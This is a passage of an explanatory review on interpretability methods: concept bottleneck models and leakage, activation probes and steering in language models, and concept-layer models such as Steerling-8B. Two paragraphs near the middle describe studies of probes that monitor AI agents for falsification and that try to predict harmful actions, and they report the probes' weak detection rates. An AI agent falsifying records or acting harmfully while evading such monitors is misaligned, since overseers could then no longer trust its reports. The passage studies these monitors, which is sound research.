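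On CUB, the standard CBM kept as much of the withheld information as a network with no concept training. The medium penalty reduced that amount with almost no loss of accuracy, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Concept accuracy stayed near 96%.

The penalty constrains what a score contains, but not where the evidence for it came from. If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a network that recognized the species from the bird's head and filled in the other concepts from that species' labels would satisfy the penalty perfectly.

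Almudévar and colleagues also object to correcting a concept by entering a percentile of the training scores, because the concept alone doesn't determine the score. In their tests, correcting several concepts sometimes raised a standard CBM's error. Corrections helped minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty the most. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the information in the scores in a related way, and reports steady gains on CUB as the experimenters corrected more groups of concepts.

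### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for controlling leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list omits something the label depends on, a model that passes on only the listed concepts can't be accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model. Leakage is then the only way to supply the missing information.

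Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that a model's internal representation consists of a part that changes when someone corrects a concept and a residual $R$ that doesn't. Sufficiency requires the residual to hold everything about the label that the concepts leave out:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

Localization requires the information about each concept to be in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term, $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, to the training loss. This term is the label loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Computing it made a concept embedding model about 10% slower to train.

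The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid CBM with a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the extra term, identified 73.3%. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939) and gained more from interventions overall. Without the extra term, it hardly responded to interventions.

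Critics say that leakage makes models uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that they rarely define interpretability, so their claim can't be disproved. He then applies the measures they commonly use. On average, 4.31 of a species' five largest weights in the hybrid's label stage were also among its five largest in the independent CBM. For two independent CBMs trained from different random starts, the overlap was 4.45. Without the extra term, the hybrid's overlap was only 2.01.

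The overlap shows that the hybrid uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but it doesn't measure how much of the prediction they account for, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 points must come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't express, yet an auditor who read only the top weights would see nearly the same explanation for both models.

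The charge of untestability also doesn't apply to every version of the criticism. The bird audit measured whether a person could rebuild a model's predictions from its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can prevent this but regards the problem as unavoidable with an incomplete list of concepts, since even a model without leakage can't fully explain the label. That argument conflates explaining the label with explaining the prediction. The independent CBM's scores fully determine its prediction, even though they explain the label badly, as its 47.6% accuracy shows. Someone auditing a decision needs to know why the model made it, even if the decision was wrong.

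Other researchers take positions in between. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts well-controlled leakage about the label as useful but rejects all leakage between concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models have both kinds. Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be benign on an incomplete benchmark such as CUB, but they ask researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

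### A score for clarity

Panousis and Marcos offer one definition that could be proved wrong. Their metric, Clarity, combines three fractions for a model that uses only a few concepts per image. Sparsity $S$ is the share of concepts the model leaves inactive, precision $P$ is the share of its active concepts that annotators also marked as present, and $A$ is accuracy on the label. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

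$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{1/S+1/P+1/A}.$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. The table gives this mean for three CUB models whose accuracy and precision appeared earlier.

| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
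| CLIP, same selection method | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, most accurate | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |

Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had probably classified the image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. The significance levels they report correspond to only eight models, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 means little. The study measured how much people trusted each model, not how often their judgments were right.

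Clarity detects models that reach the right label through wrong concepts. It would miss the leakage in the cardinal and tanager example, where "red body" is active and correct for every bird, so precision is perfect. It also needs human concept labels for every test image, which few datasets have.

### When correcting a concept makes the prediction worse

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* detects leakage with an intervention that replaces a model's predicted concepts with the true ones and compares its accuracy before and after. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on information in its concept scores other than the named concepts.

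Most such tests correct every concept, while a busy doctor might correct two or three. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, studied these partial corrections. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, they define harm as

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_{\varnothing},$$

the average label loss after the corrections minus the loss before any. They prove that benign leakage, as Espinosa Zarlenga had defined it, doesn't prevent harm. For any amount of harm, they can construct a case that meets the localization condition exactly and the sufficiency condition as closely as one likes, and in which correcting a concept raises the error by more than that amount.

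The problem arises because a correction changes the concept score but not the side channel. Suppose a model often misses the crest in dark photographs, and its side channel records that a photograph is dark. The label stage may learn that a low crest score in a dark photograph usually means a cardinal. After a person corrects the score, the label stage receives a high crest score with the darkness signal. That combination was rare in training, so the model's answer may get worse.

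Such cases provably exist. To see how common they are, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ in the training loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly lowered the average label loss, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

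They then added a loss that penalizes every harmful step:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\bigl[\max(\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S,\;0)\bigr].$$

During training, the method picks a random set $S$ of concepts to correct, then corrects one more concept $i$ and penalizes any resulting increase in the label loss $\ell$. This penalty can't change the concept predictions directly, so training has to reduce it by changing the label stage and the side channel.

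| Training | Orders with harm | Average largest harm | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.21% |
| With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}$ | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.11% |

The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because any rise in the average loss counts as harm and the largest rise in each order was small. But an average over the whole test set can hide larger harm to individual predictions. The added loss made harm rarer and much smaller, and barely reduced accuracy. The concept predictions were still slightly worse than those of a hybrid trained without either loss (mean squared error of 0.146 versus 0.141).

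Half of the orders still contained a harmful step. Verghese and colleagues also picked at random which concepts to correct, whereas a person would probably start with those that look wrong or matter most. They leave the effect of such choices to future work.

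## What does the method reveal in language models that are already trained?

A language model's activations don't come labeled with concepts, so Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin start by choosing a concept, such as "toxic". They run prompts with and without the concept through a trained model, then train an RFM to distinguish the two sets of activations. The direction the RFM relies on most is named after the concept. *Science* published the work in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. Its preprint, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), reports detailed tests of these directions as detectors.

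### A probe for every layer

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they use, has 32 layers, and each layer computes 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The method uses only the numbers for the last token, which can draw on the whole prompt. It has five steps:

1. Label each prompt 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't.
2. At each layer, fit an RFM that predicts the label from the activations.
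3. Take the top eigenvectors of the RFM's AGOP as that layer's concept vectors.
4. Project the activations onto each concept vector to get a score.
5. Fit a final predictor, either linear or another RFM, that combines the scores from all layers.

With two concept vectors per layer, step 4 reduces 131,072 numbers to 64. The final predictor is trained on validation prompts that the layer probes didn't train on, so it is less likely to overweight a layer whose probe memorized its examples. The method also flips an eigenvector's sign where necessary so that higher scores correspond to the concept.

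An RFM can find directions that a linear probe misses. Suppose a concept is present whenever one activation is far from zero, whether positive or negative. That activation has the same average with and without the concept, so a linear probe finds nothing. The RFM's predictions slope steeply on both sides of zero, so the direction gets a large eigenvalue in the AGOP. The final predictor must also be nonlinear, because the concept produces both very high and very low values along that direction.

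The method needs little data to find a direction. In the preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labeled prompts per concept. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the method in the *Science* version needed fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The researchers looked for 512 concepts, grouped into fears, experts, moods, places and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, they would use 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

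### Detecting hallucinated, toxic and untruthful text

The detection benchmarks used more data, up to about 12,000 examples for fitting and validation. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on four hallucination tasks, with the standard deviation across random data splits. In the first task, the detector judges whether an answer to a question is hallucinated. The second task applies directions learned on those questions to general prompts. In FAVA, the detector judges whether a passage contains any hallucination, and in HaluEval-Wild, it identifies which of six kinds of hallucination-prone query a user has written.

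| Detector | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Test examples per split* | *3,997* | *2,254* | *100* | *50* |
| RFM at each layer, combined by RFM | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 83.7 ± 0.2 | 68.4 ± 4.0 | 64.5 ± 6.1 |
| RFM at each layer, combined linearly | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 68.4 ± 4.0 | 63.7 ± 8.6 |
| Linear regression at both stages | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 66.1 ± 3.8 | 63.7 ± 8.6 |
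| Logistic regression at both stages | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 61.4 ± 4.2 | 66.7 ± 5.9 |
| RFM, best single layer | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 63.9 ± 3.1 | 70.2 ± 5.3 |
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 57.8 ± 4.2 | 67.9 ± 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to judge | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.2 | 54.3 ± 4.3 | 39.9 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 65.2 ± 0.7 | 65.2 ± 0.7 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 46.2 ± 4.9 |

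On HaluEval's questions, the RFM's lead over logistic regression is 0.3 points, or about 12 of the 3,997 test examples. With one layer, the RFM is less accurate than logistic regression. The RFM's advantage is clearer when the directions are transferred to general prompts, where the best single-layer RFM leads logistic regression by 11 points. Logistic regression closes almost all of that gap when it combines all the layers, and linear regression with all the layers does about as well as the combined RFMs.

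The other two test sets are too small to rank the probes. The RFM leads logistic regression by 7 points on FAVA, but accuracy there varies by about 4 points from one split to the next. On HaluEval-Wild, combining layers made the RFM less accurate, perhaps because the final predictor had only 250 validation examples from which to learn how to weigh 192 scores.

All the probes easily beat GPT-4o on HaluEval's questions, but the comparison is dated because GPT-4o is a 2024 model that OpenAI has replaced several times. The probes also learned from labeled examples of each task, whereas GPT-4o worked from a prompt. GPT-4o's two HaluEval results are identical to the last digit, which suggests that at least one was copied incorrectly. Later studies mostly compare probes with one another, so it is unclear whether a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model would still beat a current model used as a judge.

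For harmful, toxic and untruthful text, Beaglehole and colleagues report F1 scores. These are the results with the larger Llama-3.3-70B:

| Detector | Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Toxic chat (ToxicChat) | Truthfulness (TruthGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best single layer | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| RFM at each layer, combined by RFM | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression at both stages | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
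| Logistic regression at both stages | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to judge | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

The probes are almost tied on truthfulness. Each truthfulness test set has 474 statements, so chance alone would move an accuracy near 90% by about 1.4 points. On toxic chat, linear regression is slightly ahead of the RFM, and a classifier built for that dataset scored higher than both, at 0.772. The RFM's lead on harmful requests depends on the language model and on how the method combines layers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the version with RFMs at both stages scored 0.689, against 0.798 for linear regression.

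### Simpler probes with proper tuning

Beaglehole and colleagues tuned the regularization penalty for the RFM and linear regression but left logistic regression at its software defaults, which put it at a disadvantage in these tests. The penalty matters when a probe has thousands of inputs and few examples, because many directions then separate the training data perfectly.

An independent test from Northwestern University shows how much the tuning matters. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared xRFM with a logistic probe whose penalty was tuned, using six language models and six datasets, including movie reviews, hate speech and sarcasm. Their untuned version of the probe uses the default penalty in the scikit-learn software. The table shows test accuracy averaged over all 36 combinations of model and dataset.

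| Probe | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned penalty | 86.64% | 81.85% |
| xRFM | 86.37% | 81.88% |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 83.56% | 78.33% |
| Difference between class averages | 82.68% | 74.70% |

Tuning one number added about 3 points and removed xRFM's advantage. The two leading probes, xRFM and the logistic probe, did better on different datasets. On true and false statements about cities, xRFM was ahead by 1 to 4 points in all six models when averaged over layers, although both probes were near 99% at the best layer. A nonlinear probe such as xRFM may therefore help in layers where the concept is harder to read. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, the logistic probe was ahead in all six models.

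Gao and colleagues also tested whether a probe finds the same direction when the training examples change. They refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time. The logistic probe was much faster to fit than xRFM, and its directions agreed with one another more closely. The comparison of directions isn't exact, because they measured xRFM's in rescaled coordinates and the logistic probe's in the original ones. They also developed the logistic method, so they had an interest in its success. Still, an auditor should be wary of naming a direction that changes with the choice of examples.

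Other studies from 2026 also found little benefit from complex probes, though they didn't test RFMs:

- *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The AUC never differed by more than 0.01. On HaluEval's questions, every probe scored at least 0.997, so that dataset can hardly distinguish good probes from better ones.
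- *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no consistent gain from adding interactions between activations to a lie detector. On one test set, the logistic probe's AUC was 0.64 at one depth in the model and 0.31 at another. A score of 0.31 means that it usually ranked truths as more likely to be lies.
- Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested a logistic probe with a strong penalty against 12 alternatives on three models and three datasets. None did better than its AUC of 0.952, and averaging the probes from five layers raised it only to 0.954.

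Lee and colleagues trace most of the signal to one direction, the difference between the average activations for factual and hallucinated text. That direction alone gives an AUC of 0.834, and removing it lowers detection to chance. The drop necessarily follows for a linear probe, because removing the difference makes the two averages equal, and the best linear probe then gives every input the same score. The drop doesn't rule out a nonlinear signal that an RFM could find.

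Lee and colleagues found that the hallucination directions from different datasets were roughly perpendicular, so a direction labeled "hallucination" may detect only the kind of hallucination in the dataset it came from.

### What the detector audits

Adding a probe doesn't affect the language model's capabilities, because the model itself is unchanged. Computing 64 projections also takes very little compute compared with running the model. But the probe's feature matrix shows only which activations the probe relies on, and the language model under audit may rely on others.

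Suppose two activations both equal 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text, but the model's later layers use only the first. A probe that weights them equally has the top direction (0.71, 0.71). The probe is perfectly accurate, but one of the two activations it relies on has no effect on the model's output. By contrast, a model trained with a concept layer uses the concept scores to compute its output.

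In many of these benchmarks, the probed language model didn't write the text. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the responses in TruthGen, and Llama only processed them. High accuracy then means that Llama's activations are useful for classifying text written by people or other models. It doesn't show that the probe would detect when Llama's own output conflicts with its internal information.

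*AgentDecept* (2026) uses this kind of detector on AI agents. The researchers replayed records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations to detect falsification. The AUC was 0.979, but at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the records with falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. The probe may still be useful for screening, but it can't show what happened inside Gemini because it uses GLM's activations.

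Predicting a model's harmful actions from its activations before it acts is harder. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods on three families of models and report negative results for all three methods. The probes responded to the situation in the prompt, not to the harmful action that might follow. A probe that detects a tempting situation would raise an alarm whether or not the model went on to misbehave.

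### Steering as a test of use

One way to test whether a direction affects the model is to change the activations along it. Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of each layer's concept vector while the model is writing:

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\varepsilon\,c_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $c_\ell$ is the concept vector and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. They call this steering, and it often works. In one test, the vectors made Llama and Gemma rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. The RFM's vectors earned the highest ratings of five methods, with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers ran 15 programs that had received top marks, and 14 passed their tests. For translation between human languages, all five methods did about equally well.

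Successful steering shows that adding the vector changes the output, but not that the model normally uses the direction for the concept. In the toxicity example, adding (0.71, 0.71) would change the output through the first activation alone. A large $\varepsilon$ can also push the activations to values that never occur in normal use.

Beaglehole and colleagues note that there was no reason to expect the directions for detection and steering to coincide. The direction that separates English from Chinese text could, in principle, be unrelated to the one that turns English into Chinese. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared RFM directions with directions from LoRA and ReFT, two ways to adjust a model's behavior with little compute. In detecting the sentiment of movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, RFM directions averaged 83.6% across layers, compared with 66.0%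 for LoRA and 64.8% for ReFT. LoRA and ReFT are meant to change outputs, not classify inputs, so the result is better evidence of the gap between these two purposes than of the best way to build a detector.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies a model's own output layer to intermediate activations to see whether they reveal the task. In Llama and Gemma, some vectors steered the model towards a task even though this method couldn't decode the task from the activations, and steering barely changed what the method could decode. In Mistral, steering often made the task decodable, so the same test can mean different things in different models.

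An auditor who finds no working steering vector for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent that concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed which tokens and layers they used to find the vectors.

### One vector, four tasks

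Reading a direction as a concept depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activations. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests two claims that often go with it, that a larger amount of a vector means a stronger presence of its concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

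In the first experiment, published in November 2026, Hewitt trained one vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_1v$ steers the model towards only one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and each other strength steers it towards a different task. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer the model towards a different task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

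A small calculation shows how a network could respond this way. Let $s$ be the strength along a direction, and suppose a later layer computes

$$[s-1]_+-2\,[s-2]_++[s-3]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ again replaces negative values with zero. The result is 0 up to $s=1$, rises to 1 at $s=2$, and is 0 again from $s=3$ onwards. Three ordinary units are therefore enough to respond only to a middle range of strengths, and other units could respond to other ranges.

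Some directions behave as the hypothesis predicts. Beaglehole and colleagues trained an RFM to predict the star ratings of appliance reviews, then used its vectors to steer reviews of 100 other items. The average rating changed gradually with the steering strength, from very negative through moderate to very positive. They also combined concepts, such as dishonesty and Shakespearean style, by adding their vectors. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but argues that people working on safety shouldn't rely on that linearity.

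One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because gradient descent searched for vectors with these effects. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who wants to exclude them needs a precise definition of "natural". The objection still has some force when the results are applied to RFM directions, which come from labeled examples rather than from a search for strange behavior. The experiments show that a direction can have several meanings, but not how often ordinary concept vectors do.

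Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests ordinary steering vectors on a larger scale. If a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing it into sparse autoencoder features should reveal the features for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the matching features were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. The problem could be the sparse autoencoder rather than the steering vectors, since its features may be wrongly named or may divide concepts up differently.

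These results undermine what an auditor might infer from a detector's scores, but they don't lower its measured accuracy. Hewitt changes activations, whereas a detector only reads them, so a probe that was right on 93.8% of unseen answers still is. However, a score twice as high need not mean twice as much of the concept, and a name that fits a vector at one strength may not fit it at another. Testing each vector at many strengths would expose some of these failures. Testing combinations is much harder, because the 512 concepts in the *Science* study form 130,816 pairs, each of which could behave differently at different strengths.

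## Can a language model be trained to predict through named concepts?

A concept layer is part of the computation that produces a language model's output, unlike a probe, which is added to a language model after training. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in 2026, applies this idea to general text, using over 33,000 named concepts.

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B's concepts and predictions jointly, without alternating between the two. The model therefore tests whether a language model can work with a concept bottleneck, but provides little evidence about whether learning features separately from prediction helps.

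### An exact split of each output score

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and favors tokens with high scores. In an ordinary model, the last layer produces a vector $h$ (4,096 numbers in Steerling-8B), and the score for token $y$ is $h^{\top}W_y$, where $W_y$ holds the weights for that token. Steerling-8B inserts a concept layer just before this step, which rewrites the vector as

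$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the score for named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction the model has learned for it. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ do the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training to cover what the names miss. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output step is linear, so each token's score splits in the same way:

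$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i^{\top}W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j^{\top}W_y+\varepsilon^{\top}W_y.$$

Suppose the token is "goal". The concept "football matches" has a score of 0.9 and would add 2.0 at full strength, so it contributes 1.8. "Personal ambition" has a score of 0.1 and would add 3.0, so it contributes 0.3. If the unnamed concepts add 2.4 and the residual adds 0.5, the total is exactly the sum of these four contributions, 5.0. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

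The split would be exact even with random directions, because the residual equals $h$ minus the two concept sums. The split also isn't unique, since almost 135,000 directions share a space of 4,096 dimensions and many combinations of them produce the same vector. Editing a concept score at this point works only if the residual keeps its old value, because a recomputed residual would cancel the change completely.

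Training therefore has to make the model use the concepts in its predictions. It drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% in a later stage, so the model can't always rely on it. Another loss trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out, which shrinks the residual.

### Where the labels came from

Nobody could label the training text by hand, because it contains about 11 billion passages. Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas instead:

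1. An open language model, Mistral Small, wrote short tags for 44 million sample passages, which gave 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to passages and labeled the whole training text.

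The assigned concepts fit new passages only loosely. Mistral Small also rated the fit, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. In matched samples from the first two steps, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the language model did.

A label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training combines the scores of individual tokens into one for the passage:

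$$k^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t).$$

Three tokens with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. One token with a score near 1 is enough to match a positive label.

### Joint training with partly protected concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, whereas most language models predict text from left to right. A combined loss trains it to predict the correct tokens, match the concept labels, keep the residual small and keep the correlation between the named and unnamed parts low.

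Joint training risks the same leakage in language models as in image models. To limit it, Madsen and colleagues borrow from independent training and sometimes give the output step the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores. They do this every time at first and half the time later in the main run, then phase it out before the model is finished.

In a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters, continued use of true labels improved alignment, which is how well the tokens that a concept's direction favors most match the concept's name. A language model rated this match from 1 to 5. Alignment rose to about 3.7 when training continued to use true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when their use fell to zero early on. Prediction quality was about the same in both runs. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing separation, and the result supports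 it.

### How much of the prediction the named concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each score that comes from the concept layer:

$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|+|\text{residual}|}.$$

The average was 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But both figures include the unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named ones. In the "goal" example, the measure is 90%, and the named concepts supply 42 of those points. If the named concepts had contributed 0.3 and the unnamed concepts 4.2, the measure would still be 90%, but the named concepts would supply only 6 points.

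Absolute values can also mislead. If the named concepts add 4.5, the unnamed ones subtract 4.5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is again 90%, although the concepts' contributions cancel and the total equals the residual's contribution.

Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without a residual lowered performance more. In a test with the smaller model, it caused accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, to level off at 31% instead of 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. A more direct test would also remove the unnamed concepts and measure how well the model predicts from the named ones alone.

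The concept loss, which measures how well the scores match the labels, is also hard to interpret. A passage has only about eight labels out of more than 33,000, so a model could get a loss of about 0.0023 by giving every concept the same tiny probability. Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 is not much lower. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for detecting named concepts is better evidence that the scores follow the labels.

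Instruction tuning raised the measure of correlation between the named and unnamed concepts from 1.5 to 2.9, so the unnamed concepts may also carry more of what the named ones express.

### How people judged the labels

Madsen and colleagues sampled 100 concepts to test whether the names mean anything to people. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages labeled with that concept. Nine people saw only these lists, wrote their own names for them and rated whether the words formed a recognizable concept. These raters judged 55% of the lists recognizable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

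Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas label | 3.98 |
| Name written by another person | 3.50 |
| Label of a concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Label of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

In head-to-head comparisons, people chose the Atlas label over a human name 62% of the time, so they found the labels at least as good as human ones for this task. But the word lists came from the labeled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show that the model's concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. The evidence for that is the alignment rating of 3.77 out of 5, which a language model assigned.

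### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using both left-to-right prediction and diffusion. They fitted a power law to the lowest loss achievable with each amount of compute. The table shows how much loss falls for every tenfold increase in compute, calculated from their exponents.

| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
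|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues describe the effect as a small, fixed offset in these exponents, and they don't state a gap in loss at equal compute. They attribute the offset to the concept layer's share of the parameters, which falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest concept models start at a disadvantage that fades as they grow. Taken literally, the table would instead mean that concept models improve faster and would eventually outperform standard models.

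The penalty for predicting through concepts at Steerling-8B's size is extrapolated from smaller runs. Madsen and colleagues say their study spans three orders of magnitude of compute, but the amounts they list for each type of model vary by a factor of only 17 to 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted by their best fit.

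As compute increased, the concept layer contributed a larger share of the score and concepts aligned better with their names, so interpretability improved by these two measures. Steerling-8B fell slightly below what the compute trend predicted on both.

In its main benchmark result, the company compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that were released between 2023 and early 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

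| Model | Base model, 7 benchmarks | After instruction tuning, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base version of Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its peers. It is 6 points, or 11%, below the six peers' average of 57.8, and almost 16 points below the best of them. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B is 26% below the average of the five peers with scores.

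The concept layer may not be the cause of this gap. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, and its main training run included little mathematics and code. For much of that run, training also hid too many tokens at once, which Madsen and colleagues believe damaged the model's general knowledge. A later stage repaired some of this. Isolating the concept layer's effect would require comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model trained in the same way without that layer.

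Steerling-8B is much weaker than the strongest current models. It solves 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, while leading commercial models already scored above 90% in 2024. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, the instruction-tuned version scores 29.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Steerling-8B is a research-scale model from a small company, so its results can't show how much a concept layer would reduce the performance of a leading developer's production system.

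### Interpretable language models from other groups

In July 2026, a different design showed a much larger downside. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Their models have a bottleneck before every MLP. The bottleneck replaces the incoming vector with a combination of a few active features from a very long list and discards everything else.

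Storing a direction for every feature would take too much memory, so a formula computes each direction from the feature's number. Each coordinate is positive if certain binary digits of that number contain an even number of 1s, and negative if they contain an odd number. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and last digits is positive because they contain two 1s. The formula guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

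The larger model took about 8 times as long to train as an ordinary model with about the same loss, because it needed 6.7 times as much text and 1.22 times as long per token. The smaller model took about 14 times as long. Mack and colleagues compare these figures with an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for models in which training forces most of the weights to zero.

In return, the model has to use its features, because anything that reaches an MLP must pass through the active ones. Attention still has access to the full vector. Three standard tests, such as making a model complete a sentence with a different pronoun, took fewer edits to these features than to features from a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model. But the features have no names in advance, and they scored lower than the sparse autoencoders' features when a language model was used to describe them.

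The two designs help explain why estimates of the overhead differ so much. Steerling-8B's residual lets the whole vector through, and its concept layer appears to add little overhead. The parity bottleneck blocks any information its features don't express, and training takes at least 8 times as long. The models differ in many other ways, but Steerling's test without a residual also suggests that the residual reduces the overhead.

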